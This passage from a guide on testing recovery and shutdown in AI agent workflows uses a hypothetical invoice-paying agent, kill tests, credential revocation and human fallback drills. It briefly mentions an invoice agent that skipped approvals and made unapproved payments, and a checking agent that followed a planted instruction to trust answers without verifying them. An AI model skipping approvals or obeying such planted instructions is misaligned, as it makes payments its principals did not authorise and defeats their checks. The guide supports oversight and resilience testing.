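The practice is still reasonable insurance against late payments and mistakes. In an outage of 12 working days, as long as the one that hit Fable 5, the clerks could process 3,072 invoices instead of 1,920. The practice would also give the company a regular check on the agent, if someone compared the clerks' decisions with the agent's on the same invoices.

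Two hours of practice a week may be too much or too little. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately, and the company can do the same by recording each clerk's speed and errors during practice. If the clerks stay at eight an hour with one hour of practice a week, the company can drop the second hour. If they slip to six an hour even with two hours of practice, it should either add more or base its staffing plan on six.

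## Testing recovery before it is needed

Recovery mechanisms often fail to restore a run fully. In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026) searched public reports on 50 agent systems (26 coding harnesses, 12 other systems for long-running agents, and 12 research systems) for cases in which someone had used a recovery mechanism in a real run. The study counted at most one case per mechanism for each system. Of the 128 cases, 19 ended in full recovery, 54 in partial recovery, and 45 in failure, while 10 were unclear.

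Checkpoints fully recovered the run in one of 27 cases, and rollback did so in one of 15. Some users could resume a session only after deleting leftover locks by hand. A user of the coding tool Aider lost their own uncommitted work when they undid a bad edit. In Kilo Code, another coding tool, the undo function reversed the main agent's edits but not those of its helpers. Logs did best, with full recovery in seven of 25 cases and no outright failures, because they let people work out what had gone wrong. None of the 38 non-research systems offered compensating actions for an agent's effects on external services.

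These figures aren't failure rates, because in 98 of the 128 cases the only evidence from users was a GitHub issue reporting a problem. Someone whose agent resumed normally after a crash has little reason to file one. Language models also did the first sort of the cases, though Hapuarachchi checked every label. The true rates are unknown, partly because harness developers seldom publish measurements of their own recovery. A company has to test its own workflow to find out whether it can recover.

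### Starting with small faults

Testers check recovery by fault injection, which means causing a fault on purpose and watching what happens. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for. Chaos engineering, which grew out of Netflix's practice, injects faults into live systems, but a company whose agent makes payments should begin with test copies of its ledger, bank connection and email system.

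Simple tests of error handling can prevent serious failures. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2015) examined 198 failures that users of distributed systems had reported. In 92% of the catastrophic ones, the software had mishandled an error that wasn't fatal in itself. Some of the error-handling code was empty or contained only a reminder to finish it.

### Killing the agent at every step

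The first test is to kill a trial run in the middle of its work and start a replacement. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends five points for this, from work that hasn't started to work that is complete and recorded. For one of the invoice agent's payment orders, they could be:

| When the tester kills the harness | What the replacement should do |
|---|---|
| Before it logs the request | Start the payment as usual |
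| After it logs the request but before it sends it | Check with the bank, then send it with the same idempotency key |
| After the bank creates the order but before the reply arrives | Find the order and create no other |
| After the reply arrives but before the harness logs it | Find the order and create no other |
| After the harness logs the reply | Go on to the email |

The ledger entry and the email need the same five tests, so testing one invoice means killing the agent 15 times. If n independent trials produce no duplicates, the true duplicate rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), with 95% confidence, which is 18% for 15 trials and 1% for 300. Repeating the tests on 20 invoices gives 300 trials, which a program could probably run overnight.

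A recovery test has to kill the agent's process, because a planned pause can miss failures. *Resume Means Resume* found that LangGraph repeated completed work after the operating system killed the process, but not after a planned pause. The tester should also start two replacement processes at once to check whether both perform the same action. When several processes resumed the same pending approval, every one of them carried out the approved action in 36 of 40 test settings.

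The test program also needs to record that each fault actually happened, because otherwise a test in which nothing went wrong looks the same as a successful recovery. Xu had to treat the results of 500 trials on each of two operating systems as unknown because there was no proof that the planned fault, a lost or delayed reply, had occurred. A later set of trials included a record of each fault.

### Timeouts that hide a completed action

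Published tests of agents under faults give very different results. In *ReliabilityBench*, Aayush Gupta (2026) ran 1,280 trials of simulated scheduling, travel, support and shopping tasks. Agents completed 98.75% of tasks when the only faults were timeouts, and 93.75% when services limited their request rate. In *UndoBench* (2026), agents succeeded in 83.5% of trials without faults but recovered in only 39.0% of the matching trials with faults.

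The good result in ReliabilityBench is probably due to the type of timeout it tested. Its models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are old, so their age doesn't explain the result. The test program returned an error without running the tool, so retrying was always safe. A real timeout can also happen after a payment has gone through, so the invoice company should test both kinds with identical error messages, as Li did. It should also deliver some requests twice without any sign of an error.

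Workflows with several agents need tests of the messages between agents. Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, injected 15 types of fault into three such systems. One system used fixed code to filter out repeated messages, and it still completed more than 93% of the tasks it could do without faults. In another, the researchers told the checking agent to trust answers without verifying them, then planted errors in those answers. That system still completed 71% of the tasks it could normally do with DeepSeek-V3, but only 6% with the stronger GPT-5, because the checker followed the bad instruction. A company should therefore test its checking agent with planted errors instead of assuming that a better model will catch them.

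Recovery instructions in an agent's prompt can also backfire. In *AgentFaultBench*, Sachin Gupta (2026) injected faults into agents' work in a real installation of GitLab, a system for managing software projects. Some agents got a neutral reminder to continue, while others got recovery advice consisting of a list of unfinished steps and an instruction to report the task as incomplete if a step stayed blocked. GPT-4o mini succeeded in 65.7% of runs with the reminder and 57.4% with the advice. In all 20 cases where only the reminder worked, the agent with the advice gave up after the service returned a request to wait one or five seconds. A newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, did about eight points worse with the advice. A revised version of the advice, which also listed what the agent's earlier requests had done, raised correct final states from 142 to 161 out of 192 runs.

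Testers need to check the agent's steps as well as the final state. In 318 of the 1,879 runs with a known outcome, the agent left the right files but failed the full test, nearly always because it hadn't done all the reading it was supposed to do. The invoice agent made the same kind of error when it skipped approvals.

### Backups and credentials

A backup test should end with a working system, since a copy may be incomplete or unreadable. Staff should restore the latest copy into an empty account, time the restore, and compare the number and total value of the restored entries with those in the live ledger. They should use only credentials that would still work if the main account disappeared.

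To test file rollback, the tester can recreate the Aider and Kilo Code cases. A person edits one file while the agent is working, and a helper agent edits another. After the rollback, the person's edit should still be there and the helper's should be gone.

The next test is to revoke a credential while the agent is using it. Every outside system should then refuse the agent's requests, including systems that normally accept a credential until it expires. The tester has to decide beforehand how the agent should respond. In one of Sachin Gupta's tests, the agent loses permission after saving a change and can't finish the task. Stopping and reporting the refusal may then be the right response, even though the benchmark counts the run as a failure.

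### A day without the agent

Weekly practice measures how fast each clerk works, but it doesn't test whether four clerks can run the service together. Google tests this kind of coordination in its disaster recovery exercises, which began in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. The exercises break live systems and keep key people from taking part.

*Weathering the Unexpected* describes a simulated earthquake near Google's headquarters, for which the company shut down a data centre and disconnected the main campus. A system for tracking approvals moved to another site, but all the critical approvers were on the disconnected campus, and only they could appoint someone else. Urgent alerts were supposed to go to offices elsewhere, but redirecting them required a system that the outage had affected. In the first exercise, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined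 the right call. In the next, more than 100 people found it, but the line could hold only 40.

The exercises have also caused accidental outages and lost revenue, so Google requires a plan for reversing every test, and a central team monitors the tests and steps in when something goes wrong. Google exempts services it already knows would fail, because breaking them would teach nobody anything, but confidence that a service would pass is not grounds for exemption.

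The invoice company could skip the agent's run one night and have the clerks handle the most urgent invoices the next day, without help from the engineer who built the workflow. If 240 of the 1,200 invoices are due that day, the clerks must finish 120 by 13:00. If they don't, the company restarts the agent, which can finish the rest of the urgent invoices in an hour or two. If the clerks finish 256 by the end of the day, the agent needs about nine and a half hours to process the remaining 944.

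A company that has divided its suppliers into four cells can start by switching off one cell, which leaves the clerks only 300 invoices to handle.

### Five things to measure

The results of these tests are only comparable if everyone starts and stops the clock at the same points.

| Measure | How to take it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Time from alert to stop | From the alert until the run's last effect on an outside system | Stopping the clock when the stop command reports success |
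| Time to a reconciled state | From the stop until every item is correct, listed for repair, or unknown with a named owner | Checking only the items in the agent's log |
| Residue per run | Number and value of effects that remain after all repairs | Leaving out a wrong email because a correction followed |
| Duplicate effects after restart | Effects that happened more than once, according to the outside systems | Leaving out a double payment because the supplier returned the money |
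| Time to minimum service | From the decision to use the fallback until people are keeping up with the work due that day | Stopping the clock when the first clerk logs in |

On the night of the original failure, the invoice company took 30 minutes to stop the agent and another 30 to reconcile its records. The repairs left eight emails about invoices that the managers rejected and, until the supplier returned the money, one rejected payment.

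People will probably account for most of the time a recovery takes. Xu's software typically took about 0.3 seconds on Linux to settle an interrupted action, so speeding it up would save very little.

A company that runs two drills a year has too few results for an average to mean much, so it should record each result with a note of what caused the delay.

### The invoice drill

Suppose the invoice company has changed its workflow after its overnight incident. It now holds ordinary payments and emails until the bank payment run, one command stops the agent and revokes its credential, and a program releases the good payments after reconciliation. Each part has passed its own test, and the company wants to test them together.

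The trainer sets up test copies of the outside systems with 400 ordinary invoices and a simulated bank run at 13:00. A model can't be relied on to make the right mistake during the drill, so a script imitates it by sending payment requests for ten invoices that no manager has approved. The trainer has turned off the check that normally blocks such requests, since the drill tests recovery. The staff don't know what the fault will be, and the engineer who manages credentials isn't allowed to help.

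The agent starts at 09:00 and the script at 11:00. The monitor raises an alert at 11:42, an employee runs the stop command, and the last effect reaches the test bank at 11:48. By then the run has created 280 payment orders. The staff finish the reconciliation at 12:20. They have found all ten bad payments, and they tell the program to release the other 270.

The bank refuses the release program's login because the program has been using the agent's credential, which the stop command revoked at 11:48. Only the absent engineer knows how to issue a new credential, and the staff don't find the instructions until 13:25.

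| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time from alert to stop | 10 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Time to a reconciled state | 60 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Residue | None | None |
| Duplicates when a new agent does the last 120 invoices | None | None |
| Good payments released before the bank run | 270 | 0 |

The first four results are excellent, but on a real night all 270 good payments would have gone out late. So a drill also needs a target for the service itself, such as paying suppliers on time.

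The earlier tests couldn't have found this fault because the credential test ended when the bank refused the agent, and the release test used a credential that nobody had revoked. Jarmak warns that a recovery procedure can pass its test while depending on credentials that a real emergency would make unusable. Google's alerts had a similar problem.

The simple repair is to give the release program its own credential, which two people know how to renew. The company also adds a small automatic test that revokes a trial agent's credential and then releases one test payment. The company should repeat the full drill too, because the refusal at 12:20 may have hidden another fault later in the process.

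Failures that depend on what the model did are harder to turn into a repeatable test, because rerunning the agent rarely produces the same steps. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a tool that replays recorded model and tool replies for most of a run and executes new code only at chosen points. On six recorded failures, the tool's tests flagged every version without a fix and accepted the fixed ones. Six failures is a small sample, but replaying them is a sensible way to catch old failures if they return.

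### What an outsider should ask to see

People who didn't build a workflow, such as a customer, an auditor or a new manager, may have to judge whether it is ready. Plans and assurances are weak evidence, so each item on this list requires a record of something that happened.

| The workflow is ready if | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The company knows how to undo each of the agent's actions, and by when | An inventory that covers every type of action in last month's log |
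| The staff can stop an agent that doesn't cooperate | Outside systems' records showing no new effects after a test stop |
| Someone responds to an alert at any hour, or the run pauses itself | Times from an unannounced night test |
| A killed run restarts without repeating anything | Results of at least 300 kills, with proof that each fault occurred and counts from the outside systems |
| The staff can find errors without relying on the agent's account | A list of errors planted in a drill beside a list of those the staff found |
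| The backups work | A timed restore into an empty account, with credentials the agent can't reach |
| People can provide the minimum service | Output and error counts from the last day without the agent |
| Nobody can restart a misbehaving agent on their own impulse | A signed restart decision that states the suspected cause and what has changed |
| The company fixes what its drills reveal | A repeat test for each earlier failure |

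For the invoice company, all of this evidence should be less than six months old, and some of it goes out of date sooner. *Resume Means Resume* notes that two faults in LangGraph's resume behavior appeared in one series of releases and were gone in a later one. So the company should repeat the kill tests whenever it changes the model, the harness or a tool, even if the last full drill was a week ago.

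An outsider should also choose one item and watch the staff do it. Stopping the agent is a good choice because it takes a few minutes on a trial run. Whoever is on duty that night should demonstrate it.
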